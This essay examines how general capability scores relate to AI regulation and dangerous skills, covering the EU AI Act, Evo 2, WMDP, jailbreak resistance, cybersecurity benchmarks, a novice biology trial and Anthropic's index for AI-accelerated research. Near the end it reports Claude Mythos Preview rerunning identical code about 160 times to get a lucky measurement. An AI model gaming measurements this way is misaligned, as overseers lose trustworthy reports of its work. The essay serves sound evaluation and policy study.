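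The tests come from ADeLe, which rates how much of each ability a question demands. A model's level in an ability is the demand at which it answers half the questions correctly. If a model gets 85 percent of reasoning questions right at level 2, 65 percent at level 3 and 35 percent at level 4, its reasoning level is 3.5, because its success rate passes 50 percent halfway between levels 3 and 4. When calculating success at a given level, evaluators discard questions that demand more than that level of any other ability, so a failure caused by difficult wording doesn't count as a failure of reasoning.

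This model would score about 85 percent on a benchmark of level 2 questions and 35 percent on one of level 4 questions, although its ability is the same. An average of benchmark accuracies would therefore depend on which benchmarks were included, which is partly why Burden and colleagues reject such averages.

Classifying a model still requires a rule for combining its four ability levels. One option is to compare their mean with a threshold. Another is to require a minimum level in a certain number of abilities, such as three out of four. With a threshold of 4, a model with levels of 5, 5, 5 and 1 would pass under the arithmetic mean, which is exactly 4, and under the three-out-of-four rule. It would fail under the harmonic mean, which is 2.5, and under a rule requiring level 4 in every ability.

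For the 15 language models in the study, the choice of mean made little difference. The table shows seven of them.

| Model | Arithmetic mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 5.33 | 5.19 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 4.40 | 4.34 |
| GPT-4o | 3.90 | 3.84 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.73 | 3.70 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 3.68 | 3.64 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.30 | 2.26 |
| Davinci-002 | 0.90 | 0.77 |

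The threshold matters far more. Burden and colleagues don't recommend one, but they say that 4.0 fits regulatory expectations well and that GPT-4o reaches it. In their own table, GPT-4o scores only 3.90. Only four of the 15 models reach 4.0, and Llama 3.1 405B isn't one of them. Llama is presumably among the most advanced general-purpose models under the Act's compute rule, but a threshold of 4.0 would mean it wasn't general-purpose.

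A high threshold is a problem because it tests how advanced a model is as well as how general it is. Most people would call GPT-3.5 Turbo a general model, because it could write letters, summarise articles and answer questions on almost any subject, though often badly. A threshold of 2.25 would include it and still exclude Davinci-002, an older type of model that only continues text.

Burden and colleagues also suggest tying the levels to human performance, so that about one person in 1,000 could solve a level 3 question and one in 10,000 a level 4 question. This would give the numbers a clearer meaning, but is difficult for the hardest questions. Confirming that only one person in 100,000 can solve a question would take roughly 100,000 test-takers, so the researchers would estimate the top of the scale from easier questions and from experts' results. A question's level would also depend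 on who took the test, since scientists and the general public would find different questions hard.

All 15 models were language models, so the results can't show whether the test excludes specialised models. The closest to a specialised model was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which DeepSeek built from a version of Alibaba's Qwen trained especially for mathematics. It scored almost as high as Llama 3.1 405B, which has more than 50 times as many parameters. None of the four abilities directly measures knowledge of subjects such as law or biology, where a much larger model should have an advantage. The small model can follow ordinary instructions, so it may be correct to call it general-purpose, but its score gives little idea of how useful it would be outside mathematics.

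### A genome model under both tests

Evo 2 is a much clearer specialist. The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, released it with several partners in February 2025. It learned from DNA in the way that a language model learns from text, by predicting the next letter of a sequence. Researchers use it to estimate whether a mutation is harmful and to write new stretches of DNA. According to its developers, the largest version has 40 billion parameters and learned from 9.3 trillion DNA letters. The usual rule of thumb gives a rough estimate of its training compute:

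$$6 \times (40 \times 10^{9}) \times (9.3 \times 10^{12}) \approx 2.2 \times 10^{24}$$

That is about 22 times the Commission's threshold, so Evo 2 meets the first condition. The second depends on whether DNA counts as language. Evo 2 outputs strings of letters, but nobody can use them to hold a conversation or explain an idea, and the Commission set the condition because language has these uses. On the most natural reading, Evo 2 doesn't meet it.

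Evo 2 could still qualify through the exception for models that turn out to be general, but the Commission's examples suggest that it would not. The Commission treats models of weather and physical systems as narrow, and Evo 2's tasks all involve DNA, though judging mutations, locating genes and designing sequences are arguably distinct. None of the examples is a biological model, so this is an inference from the nearest cases.

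Burden and colleagues' test gives the same result for a different reason. Evo 2 continues DNA sequences, but a user can't ask it to summarise a contract or solve a logic puzzle, so it would probably fail the first step. If a regulator passed it on that step anyway, someone would have to write comprehension and reasoning tests in DNA, because the procedure requires tests in a form the model can handle. Burden and colleagues acknowledge that some kinds of output are too limited for a model to show such abilities.

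| | Commission's guidelines | Burden and colleagues' test |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Far above the threshold | Not part of the test |
| Reason for exclusion | Generates no language, and works only with DNA | Can't take instructions for varied tasks |
| Result for Evo 2 | Probably not general-purpose | Probably not general-purpose |

The tests would be more likely to give different results for an image generator. It would meet the Commission's criterion if its training took enough compute, but it might do badly on logical reasoning.

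Both results for Evo 2 would probably change if its developers also trained it to answer a broad range of questions in English. It would then generate text and follow instructions, and could well count as general-purpose, even if its skill with DNA stayed the same. Neither test measures that skill, so a regulator cannot use either one to judge whether the model is dangerous.

### The case for a separate rule

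Leaving specialised models out makes sense for most of the duties. Companies that build products on a general model need to know what it can and can't do, whereas a transcription model has one obvious use. A copyright policy would achieve little for a model trained on DNA from public databases. The Act also regulates many specialised products based on how they are used. From December 2027, for example, it will place duties on high-risk systems for recruitment or critical infrastructure, whether or not the underlying model is general-purpose.

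That protection depends on a product's intended purpose, which Mayer Brown explains is the use that the provider specifies in its instructions, sales materials and technical documents. This works for software that ranks job applicants, but it works badly for a genome model that someone misuses to design a pathogen, because no developer would list that as a purpose.

Luiza Jarovsky, who writes about AI governance, called the exception for narrow models probably the most important part of the guidelines, because it exempts them despite their training compute, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. The exception hardly matters for a model that removes scratches from photographs, but it matters more for biological models. In 2025, researchers used Evo models to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and some of the viruses worked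 in the laboratory. Such viruses could help treat antibiotic-resistant infections, but a model that could design working viruses that infect humans would have a dangerous capability.

Anyone who wanted to misuse such a model would still need laboratory skills and equipment, and most people who use genome models are doing ordinary research. This is a good reason to keep the duties light but a weaker reason to have none, because the duties that would be most useful here, such as testing for dangerous capabilities and protecting the model against theft, apply under the Act only to general-purpose models with systemic risk.

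A rule for one field can impose some of these duties on a model without classifying it as general-purpose. President Joe Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 required companies to report their training plans, security measures and safety test results to the federal government for any model trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was $10^{23}$. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, a month before Evo 2 came out. Evo 2's estimated compute was far above the biological threshold and far below the general one, so only the biological threshold could have covered a model like it.

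The lower threshold also had weaknesses, because compute doesn't measure what a biological model has learned. Evo 2's developers left viruses that infect animals and plants out of its training data to make misuse harder. Training a billion-parameter model on a trillion letters of these viruses' DNA would take only about $6 \times 10^{21}$ operations. The order wouldn't have covered such a model, even though it could be more dangerous than Evo 2.

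The word "mainly" left another gap. Suppose a company used $2 \times 10^{25}$ operations to train a model on 60 percent ordinary text and 40 percent biological sequences. Training on the biological part alone would have taken about 80 times the lower threshold, but the order would have applied the general threshold of $10^{26}$, so it would not have covered the model. Under the EU's rules, the same model would almost certainly be general-purpose, and its total compute would be enough for the Act to presume systemic risk.

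## How closely general scores track dangerous capabilities

A general score can give early warning of dangerous skills only if those skills rise with general capability. They have done so across generations of models, and there is strong evidence that models with higher general scores also know more of the biology, chemistry and cybersecurity that someone could misuse. A general score is a weaker guide to a particular new model, which can be much better or worse in one dangerous field than models with similar scores. It is even harder to establish whether higher scores lead to more harm in the world.

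### A test of weapons knowledge

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced a set of multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity that test knowledge that would be useful for building weapons or attacking computer systems. WMDP stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. Scores on these questions are only a proxy for dangerous capability, because a model that knows the answers might still be of little practical help to an attacker.

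In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) compared WMDP and many other safety benchmarks with a general capability score. They suspected that many supposed measures of safety measure general capability instead, which would let a developer present an ordinary improvement in capability as progress on safety, a practice they call safetywashing.

To build the general score, Ren and colleagues collected the results of 26 chat models on 12 benchmarks, including MMLU, school mathematics and medical exam questions. They standardised these results and took the first principal component (PC1), which captured 70.8 percent of the variance. Mixtral 8x22B scored 4.85 on this component, and a Qwen 1.5 model with half a billion parameters scored −7.56. They then calculated the rank correlation between the general score and each safety benchmark, and did the same with training compute for the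 21 models that had an estimate.

| WMDP subject | Correlation with general score | Correlation with training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | 0.875 | 0.911 |
| Chemistry | 0.811 | 0.830 |
| Cybersecurity | 0.860 | 0.857 |

Ren and colleagues report these correlations as negative because they count a model as safer when it knows less about weapons. The negative sign therefore means that the more capable models knew more in all three subjects.

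These correlations are about as high as those of ordinary capability tests. PC1 captured 70.8 percent of the variance, so a typical benchmark among the 12 has a correlation of about 0.84 with it (the square root of 0.708). WMDP wasn't one of the 12, but it followed the general score just as closely, so for these models it was in effect another test of general knowledge.

The format of WMDP probably contributes to this correlation. Like WMDP, several of the 12 general benchmarks consist of multiple-choice questions on technical subjects, so a model that is good at such exams would do well on both. The correlation could be lower for a test that requires the model to carry out a long task.

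Training compute predicted WMDP results about as well as the general score did. A regulator that knew how much compute had gone into these models would have learned little more about their weapons knowledge by running 12 benchmarks. This may not hold over longer periods, as training methods become more efficient.

A model's danger also depends on whether it refuses to share what it knows. Ren and colleagues measured how well models resisted three kinds of jailbreak, which are prompts designed to get around refusals. The correlations between resistance and general capability ranged from −0.43 to −0.28, so more capable models tended to be slightly easier to jailbreak. The general score was therefore a poor guide to how well these models' refusals held up, although it was a good guide to what they knew.

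### Why one model can depart from the pattern

The 26 models differed greatly in size and ability, which makes a high correlation more likely. Regulators mostly need to compare leading models, whose general scores are much closer together.

A standard formula shows how much this matters. Suppose that the general scores of the leading models are spread only $k$ times as widely as those of the full set, while their WMDP results still scatter just as much around the values one would predict. A correlation of $r$ then becomes

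$$r_k = \frac{kr}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + k^2r^2}}$$

For biology, $r$ is 0.875 if we treat the rank correlation as an ordinary one. If the leading models are spread a quarter as widely as the full set, the correlation among them falls to 0.41, just above the 0.40 threshold below which Ren and colleagues call a correlation low. The same data can therefore support a confident comparison between a weak model and a strong one while providing very little evidence about how two strong models compare.

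A developer can also deliberately break the link between general scores and dangerous capabilities through unlearning, which is extra training that removes selected knowledge from a model while keeping the rest. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility*, a 2026 paper, tested an unlearning method on two small models, Phi-1.5B and Zephyr-7B. The material to forget was papers and documents from dangerous fields, and the material to keep was ordinary encyclopedia text. Compared with an earlier technique called RMU, the method left both models with lower WMDP accuracy in biology and cybersecurity and slightly higher MMLU accuracy.

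After successful unlearning, a model has less knowledge of weapons than its general score would predict. A model specialized in virology could be more dangerous than its general score would predict, which is more worrying. The correlation across 26 models doesn't rule out either case, because it could appear even if none of them had been trained in such unusual ways.

### Forecasts from a general score

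A stricter test is to predict how new models will do before seeing their results. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, compared six ways of doing this. Two of them predict a benchmark score directly, from either a model's release date or its training compute. The other four first predict a general score and then use it to predict the benchmark:

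$$z = ax + b$$

$$y = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(cz + d)}}$$

Here $x$ is the release date or the logarithm of training compute, $z$ is the general score, and $y$ is the benchmark score. The researchers estimate $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ from earlier models. The general score is either PC1 or the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two answers from anonymous models.

They tested the methods on 38 models and six benchmarks from the Open LLM Leaderboard. In each round, they fitted the formulas to older models and used them to predict the results of newer ones. The table shows the typical error, in percentage points, for the best models of their time.

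| Method | Starting from training compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct prediction | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| By way of Elo | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| By way of PC1 | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Using PC1 reduced the error in both columns, which suggests that general capability is a useful intermediate step. Using Elo helped only when the forecast started from the release date. When the forecast started from compute, using Elo raised the error to 19.7 points, the largest of the six.

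An error of 8 points is small enough for forecasting the general course of progress, but it matters a great deal near a danger threshold. Suppose a test has a threshold of 60 percent and the forecast for the next model is 55 percent. If errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 8.2 points, the model has about a 27 percent chance of crossing the threshold. The error could be larger for forecasts further ahead, since some of the periods used to measure it were only two months long.

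Pimpale and colleagues then forecast results on three tests for agents, which are AI systems that carry out longer tasks with software tools. They used release dates and Elo ratings because both are public for nearly all leading models. One of the tests was Cybench, a set of 40 exercises from cybersecurity competitions. They forecast a Cybench score for January 2026 of 55 percent with simple tools and 66 percent with the best available setup. They expected the best setup to reach 90 percent around December 2026, with a 95 percent interval from April 2026 to April 2029.

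The milestone seems to have come early. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners on 7 April 2026, and Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that the model essentially saturates Cybench. If that means a score of at least 90 percent, the model reached the milestone about eight months before the central forecast, at the start of the forecast interval. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecasts might be too cautious because they didn't account for models that use more computation to reason before answering. One early result doesn't discredit the method, but a regulator relying on the December forecast would have been unprepared.

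Elicitation can matter more than forecasting error. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, with Pimpale and colleagues' simple tools, but 62.2 percent in the best public system they knew of. The model's general score was the same in both cases, so no formula based on that score alone could have predicted both results.

Forecasting a particular skill is also harder than forecasting an average. Pimpale and colleagues cite a 2024 study by David Owen, who found that training compute predicted models' combined performance on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, but not their performance on individual tasks. A dangerous capability is usually more like an individual task than an average of many. None of the three agent forecasts covered biology or chemistry, so they provide no evidence about those fields.

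### Claude Mythos Preview's lead in cybersecurity

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview as a leap in cybersecurity skills and let partner organisations use it to secure their software. To check the claim, Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into a separate index called the Cyber-ECI.

Epoch AI fitted a straight line to the Cyber-ECI scores of leading models since early 2025 and measured how far ahead of the line each new model was.

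| Model | Months ahead of the Cyber-ECI trend | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 | 3 to 13 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 | 1 to 5 |

In April 2026, Mythos Preview had roughly the cybersecurity ability that the trend predicted for November 2026, with an interval from July 2026 to May 2027. The two models' intervals overlap, but some of the uncertainty is about the trend itself and affects both in the same way.

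Mythos's general score was less unusual. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, wrote that Mythos was "not actually far off trend" on the ECI. He was responding to alarm over METR's time horizons and pointed to the ECI as a broader measure. He relied on a graph by the technology writer Ramez Naam rather than his own analysis.

Together, the two results suggest that the general score alone would have underestimated the model's cybersecurity skills by several months. This fits the "Claudiness" that Epoch AI found earlier, meaning that Claude models are relatively good at working with software tools.

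The size of the gap is uncertain because the measurements of the general and cybersecurity leads are both uncertain. The frontier rises by 14 points a year on the general ECI, so a 7-month lead would be about 8 points. The newest models' general scores have intervals about 6 points wide, so a model that appears to be exactly on trend could be two or three months ahead of it. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on Anthropic's technical report, adds that most of the benchmarks in Anthropic's version of the index were too easy for Mythos Preview, which made its score less certain. If both leads were really 3 months, there would be no gap. The best estimates suggest a gap of several months, but nobody has published an interval for the difference.

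Some of the disagreement about Mythos Preview arose because people were discussing different versions. Researchers ran some of the first tests on an early version that was very close to GPT-5.5 in cybersecurity. Partners received a much stronger version in April, and Epoch AI's 7-month figure refers to that one. Marcus doesn't specify which version received the general score. If it was the early one, part of the gap would come from comparing different versions.

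The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the April version of Mythos Preview on two simulated computer networks. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that it completed the first in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for GPT-5.5, and was the first model to complete the second, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. Ten attempts are too few for a precise comparison. If the two models were equally good and had nine successes between them on the first network, Mythos Preview would still lead by three or more about 18 percent of the time.

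Saturated tests had also hidden the difference between the models, which became clear only on newer, harder tests. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) describes the same problem across the field, where older tests of isolated tasks no longer show what the leading models can do in realistic settings.

The 7-month figure depends heavily on a few tests. Much of the lead comes from two new benchmarks, AISI's simulated networks, and a test that Anthropic designed itself. Epoch AI also had to estimate the highest achievable score on two benchmarks because some of their tasks are faulty or impossible. For one, it set the maximum at 65 percent but found that any value from 50 percent up gave similar results.

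### Finding weaknesses and exploiting them

The name Cyber-ECI is broader than what the index measures. Attackers need to find a weakness in software and then develop a way to exploit it, but most of the index's benchmarks test only the second skill. The evidence for a jump therefore applies mainly to exploiting known weaknesses.

Epoch AI found no benchmark for finding weaknesses in source code that was still hard enough for the best models, so it used the number of serious vulnerabilities that 21 large organisations disclosed. The count was 142 percent above the 2025 level in April 2026 and 262 percent above it in May. In June, according to Epoch AI, the organisations disclosed about 1,500, more than 3.5 times the highest monthly figure before Mythos Preview.

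The timing suggests that the model had a large effect, but spending also rose sharply. Anthropic offered its partners up to $100 million of free use, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that much computation. No comparison group used an older model with the same budget. Mythos Preview added little in one of the few cases where other AI tools had already searched thoroughly. It found one minor vulnerability in curl, a widely used and heavily checked piece of software, and raised four false alarms.

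Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding vulnerabilities, and that Mythos Preview's advantage probably lies in raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws are serious. A regulator assessing "cyber capability" would therefore get different results for different parts of it, even from an index devoted to that field.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by leading AI developers, disputes that there was a jump, arguing that the cybersecurity skills of Mythos and GPT-5.5 follow a long-standing trend. But AISI reports that both models substantially exceeded its trends for the length of cybersecurity tasks that AI can complete. AISI had estimated in November 2025 that this length doubled every 8 months, and in February 2026 that it doubled every 4.7 months. At the faster rate, a model with a 7-month lead could complete tasks almost three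 times as long.

Part of this disagreement is about which trend to use. Progress that seems sudden compared with a line fitted to 2025 data may fit a steeper or curved trend. AISI says it is unclear whether the two models mark the start of a new, faster trend. Either way, the relationship between general scores and cybersecurity skills may be changing, so using 2025 models to estimate those skills from general scores could understate what 2026 models can do.

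Later results also show large gains between generations. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, worked with OpenAI to evaluate OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 cybersecurity challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. This set of tests showed the largest improvement of the three Irregular ran, so the figures don't represent progress in cybersecurity as a whole.

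### From test scores to harm

An AI agent can carry out many cybersecurity tasks by itself, so a realistic test can be fairly similar to the real activity. AISI still calls its evaluations an imperfect measure of real-world impact. Tests are less similar to the real activity in biology, where a person has to turn the model's advice into laboratory work.

By early 2025, models were scoring very well on biology tests. OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 percent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026). But this result doesn't show whether the model could help a beginner succeed in a laboratory.

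Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this with a randomised trial of 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on tasks that used a harmless virus to model the steps of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. 77 of them could use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, while the other 76 could use only the internet. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

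The main outcome was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Before the results were known, subject experts and forecasters with strong track records predicted the success rates.

| | With language models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast for the three core tasks | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Completed the three core tasks | 5.2% (4 people) | 6.6% (5 people) |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% |

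The models did not measurably improve the main outcome, although the forecasters had expected them to more than double the success rate. The group with language models did better on the cell-growing task, but the difference was just short of statistical significance.

So few people finished the core tasks that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. If the models had doubled the odds of success, the rate would have risen from 6.6 percent to about 12 percent, and the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting an increase of that size.

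After seeing that completion rates were low, Hong and colleagues designed an analysis that combined the results of all five tasks in the study. They estimated that language models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 percent credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Participants with language models also had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. The trial is thus fairly good evidence against a very large benefit from the models of mid-2025, but it does not rule out a moderate one.

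Benchmark and laboratory results may differ because experts write the benchmark questions, whereas a beginner may not know what to ask or notice that an answer is wrong. Hong and colleagues also found that people who used the models more didn't do better on the cell-growing task. Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with access to the models came to think them less helpful, while those without access became more convinced that the models would have helped.

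Some of a model's ability can be lost when a person uses it, even if the task is only to answer questions. The Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions about problems in experiments. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that leading experts averaged 22 percent on portions of it and novices using language models averaged 28 percent. The latest models scored between 55 and 61 percent on their own. The novices may have used older models, which would account for part of the difference, but a model's own score is a poor estimate of what a beginner can do with it.

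Another common explanation is a lack of tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people acquire by working in a laboratory and can't easily learn from text. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) analysed the participants' conversations with the models and found that the models often gave incorrect advice, so tacit knowledge wasn't the only barrier. It also found that 2026 models gave more accurate advice, so later models may remove some of the obstacles that held the participants back.

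Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, warn against relying on inexperience as a safeguard, because they think the simplest kinds of biological misuse require only basic laboratory skills. The trial measured how much language models helped beginners, not how much skill an attacker needs. Its results may not apply to people with some training, who are better able to recognise bad advice and ask useful follow-up questions. Participants were also given a fully equipped laboratory and materials, and failing to get either could stop someone outside the trial. Newer models give better advice and so could plausibly help more, but measuring how much would take another laboratory trial with people.

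## Anthropic's use of a general index to look for faster AI progress

AI models could also become dangerous by speeding up AI development, because new capabilities might then arrive faster than developers can build safeguards for them. Since April 2026, Anthropic has looked for signs of such a speedup by using its own version of the ECI to measure how fast its models' general scores rise. It reports the results in system cards, which are documents about a model's abilities and safety tests.

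### A threshold for automated research

In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, dated 7 April, the company judged the model by version 3.1 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Under that version, a model crosses the threshold for automated AI research if either of these conditions holds:

- The model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers at competitive cost, which Anthropic defines as within a factor of five.
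- AI progress has accelerated dramatically, for example by doubling its pace, for reasons related to the automation of AI research.

Anthropic describes a doubling as roughly two years of progress in one year. Only acceleration caused by AI counts toward the threshold, so speedups from hiring people, buying more computing power or having a good idea do not.

A general index can't show which of these causes is behind a speedup, so Anthropic uses it as a first check. If overall progress isn't speeding up, the company can be reasonably sure that AI isn't speeding it up. If progress is speeding up, someone has to investigate the cause.

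The first half of this reasoning has a gap, because help from AI could hide a slowdown in everything else. Suppose researchers used to raise the best score by 1 point a month, but ideas have become harder to find and they now raise it by only half a point. If AI models add another half point, progress is twice as fast as it would be without them, yet the score still rises by the same 1 point a month.

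### Dividing one slope by another

Anthropic compares the rate of progress in a recent period with the rate in an earlier one:

$$\text{slope ratio} = \frac{\text{points gained per month in the later period}}{\text{points gained per month in the earlier period}}$$

If progress goes from 1 point a month to 2, the ratio is 2. But suppose the later period covers only three months and a gain of 6 points, and the newest model's score could be wrong by 3 points in either direction. The true gain is then between 3 and 9 points, so the ratio could be anywhere from 1 (no acceleration) to 3. After a full year at 2 points a month, the gain would be 24 points, and the same error would leave the ratio between 1.75 and 2.25. The ratio is therefore least reliable just after a new model appears, which is when Anthropic has to assess that model.

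The scores come from the Anthropic ECI, or AECI. Anthropic adapted Epoch AI's method, which uses item response theory, and added its own benchmark results to the public ones. The data cover about 300 models, most of them from Epoch AI's dataset, and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal to Anthropic. Only a few models and benchmarks link the internal results to the public ones, so AECI values aren't comparable with public ECI values.

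Anthropic measures the trend using only those of its own models that scored higher than all their predecessors, and takes each model's best result across settings. It then fits one straight line up to a chosen breakpoint and another after it, and divides the later slope by the earlier one. The choice of breakpoint is somewhat arbitrary, so Anthropic tried each of the three models before Mythos Preview as the breakpoint.

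### The bend in April 2026

The slope ratio came out between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on the breakpoint. The table shows the two ends of that range.

| Breakpoint | Earlier slope (points a year) | Later slope (points a year) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.3 |

The earlier slopes are almost the same, so the difference comes from the later ones. The steeper line depends on two models and covers only two months, because Anthropic released Opus 4.6 on 5 February. If Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview a month later with the same score, the steeper slope would have been about a third lower and the ratio about 2.9. An announcement date is weak evidence of when a model became capable. Anthropic's staff had been using an early version of Mythos Preview since 24 February.

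Mythos Preview's score was also uncertain because it depended heavily on the few AECI benchmarks that were hard enough for the model. Anthropic names the choice of benchmarks as its greatest uncertainty, since another reasonable selection could have given more or less weight to the model's strengths. It used the benchmarks it regularly tracks, which it acknowledges is also a selection.

Anthropic checked the result by removing groups of benchmarks and models, and by refitting the index at each past release date with only the data available then. The refitting tested whether every new model had looked like a break in the trend at the time. Anthropic describes the slope ratio as relatively stable under the removals, but concludes that the size of the bend varied significantly with changes to the data and method. These statements are consistent if the bend stayed upward in these checks while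 its size changed.

The published error bars probably understate the uncertainty. Anthropic recalculates the index 100 times, each time with a random 80 percent of the benchmarks, and reports the range that contains the middle 95 percent of the results. Any two of these selections have most of their benchmarks in common, so the results agree with each other more than results from entirely new benchmarks would. For a plain average of many benchmarks, the spread across such selections is only half the uncertainty that comes from the choice of benchmarks:

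$$\sqrt{\frac{1-0.8}{0.8}} = 0.5$$

The AECI isn't a plain average, but the same reasoning suggests that its intervals should be roughly twice as wide.

The ratio also depends on how the scale is spaced. Steady progress on the ECI has a slope ratio of 1, but on the equally valid exponential scale the same progress would have a ratio of about 2.6 from one year to the next. A ratio of 2 on the AECI therefore doesn't establish that progress has doubled in the policy's sense.

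### Outside readings of the jump

In *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, a statistician who has worked with both METR and Epoch AI extracted the AECI values from Anthropic's chart because the company had not published the numbers. The values correlated closely with METR's time horizons, with an $R^2$ above 0.99 on a logarithmic scale. This is some evidence that the AECI measures more than success on Anthropic's internal tests, although any two measures that rise steadily over the same years will usually correlate strongly.

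The statistician used this relationship to predict that Mythos Preview would succeed half the time on tasks that take a person about 40 hours. METR couldn't confirm that with its existing tasks, the longest of which takes 30 hours.

The statistician also found that Anthropic had set the wrong version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 points, using the later one instead of the original. Anthropic corrected this in its next system card, for Claude Opus 4.7. The mistake shouldn't affect the slope ratio, because shifting or stretching the whole scale doesn't change the ratio between two slopes. But it may partly explain why Anthropic's figure for the rate before Mythos Preview fell from about 15.7 points a year in the first card to 13.6 in the second.

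On the corrected scale, Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above the earlier trend, or about five months ahead of it. Marcus had judged the model close to trend on the public scale. The internal benchmarks may explain some of the disagreement. A developer that tracks certain tests every week has more chances to improve its models on them than on tests it rarely runs, even if it never trains on the questions.

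### Four reasons for ruling out AI as the cause

Anthropic accepted that its progress had sped up, but gave what it calls four independent reasons why this wasn't a twofold acceleration caused by AI.

Anthropic's most direct argument is that people made the advances behind the gains. It interviewed the researchers, who confirmed that they had worked without significant help from the AI models available at the time. Outsiders can't check this, because Anthropic considers the details too sensitive to publish. It gave more information to external reviewers, but the system card's account of external testing describes only how well the model did research tasks and gives no reviewer's opinion of where the gains came from. The interviews may also have missed some of the help that models gave, because researchers would remember if a model had supplied the central idea but may not notice how much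 time it saved them on routine code.

Anthropic's next argument concerns timing. The slope up to Mythos Preview reflects the work that went into building it, so any help from AI came from earlier models, and Mythos Preview's own effect on later models was still unknown. Anyone can check this reasoning, and it is sound as a defence of Mythos Preview. But if earlier models had doubled the pace of progress, Anthropic would have crossed its threshold without noticing. The argument about timing is therefore reassuring only if the claim about human research is also true. The index will also detect a real acceleration late, after the models responsible have been in use for some time.

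Anthropic also argues that faster work by individuals doesn't speed up research by the same amount. Technical staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. But researchers also need computing power to test their ideas at scale, and that doesn't grow when they write code faster. Anthropic calculated that the fourfold gain made overall progress less than twice as fast, and that doubling the pace of progress would take a gain of roughly 40-fold.

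A simple formula often used in economics shows what this assumes. If $u$ is the productivity gain and $\varepsilon$ measures how strongly progress responds to it, then

$$\text{speed-up in progress} = u^{\varepsilon}$$

If a 40-fold gain doubles the speed of progress, $\varepsilon$ is about 0.19, and a fourfold gain makes progress about 1.3 times as fast. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, has estimated that a fourfold gain would make progress about 1.75 times as fast.

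| | Anthropic | Greenblatt |
|---|---|---|
| Implied value of $\varepsilon$ | 0.19 | 0.40 |
| Progress with a fourfold productivity gain | 1.3 times as fast | 1.75 times as fast |
| Productivity gain needed to double progress | about 40-fold | about 5.6-fold |

Greenblatt estimated that Anthropic was already close to its threshold and that a modest further improvement would cross it. Outsiders can do this arithmetic but can't check Anthropic's value for $\varepsilon$, because Anthropic didn't publish it.

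The fourfold figure is weak evidence too. Anthropic later disclosed that it came from an informal Slack poll in which 130 employees chose to take part. It warned that quick answers to such a question are unlikely to be reliable. Since the comparison is with no AI, the figure also includes help that staff already had from earlier models.

Finally, Anthropic says that when it investigated early reports of major discoveries by Mythos Preview, the contributions were real but smaller than first reported. Some turned out to be careful execution of an approach that a person had specified. Anthropic doesn't say how many reports it investigated, so an outsider can't judge how representative they were. It admits that following up only on claims of success biases the picture, since this leaves out contributions that nobody reported. Reliable execution can also speed up research a good deal, especially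 in a company with more ideas than people to try them.

Together, the reasons make a doubling caused by AI seem unlikely, but how persuasive they are depends mostly on the interviews and $\varepsilon$, which outsiders cannot examine.

### What decided the matter

Anthropic's main reason for concluding that Mythos Preview hadn't crossed the threshold was its experience of using the model every day, rather than the index. That experience suggested that the model wasn't close to replacing research staff, especially senior ones. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer made this judgement after talking to employees and observing their work.

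In one of the failures described in the system card, Mythos Preview ran about 160 more experiments after it had finished speeding up a program. Most of them reran identical code to try to get a lucky measurement. Of the 18 people Anthropic surveyed, one thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50 percent chance of doing so after three months' work on the software around it.

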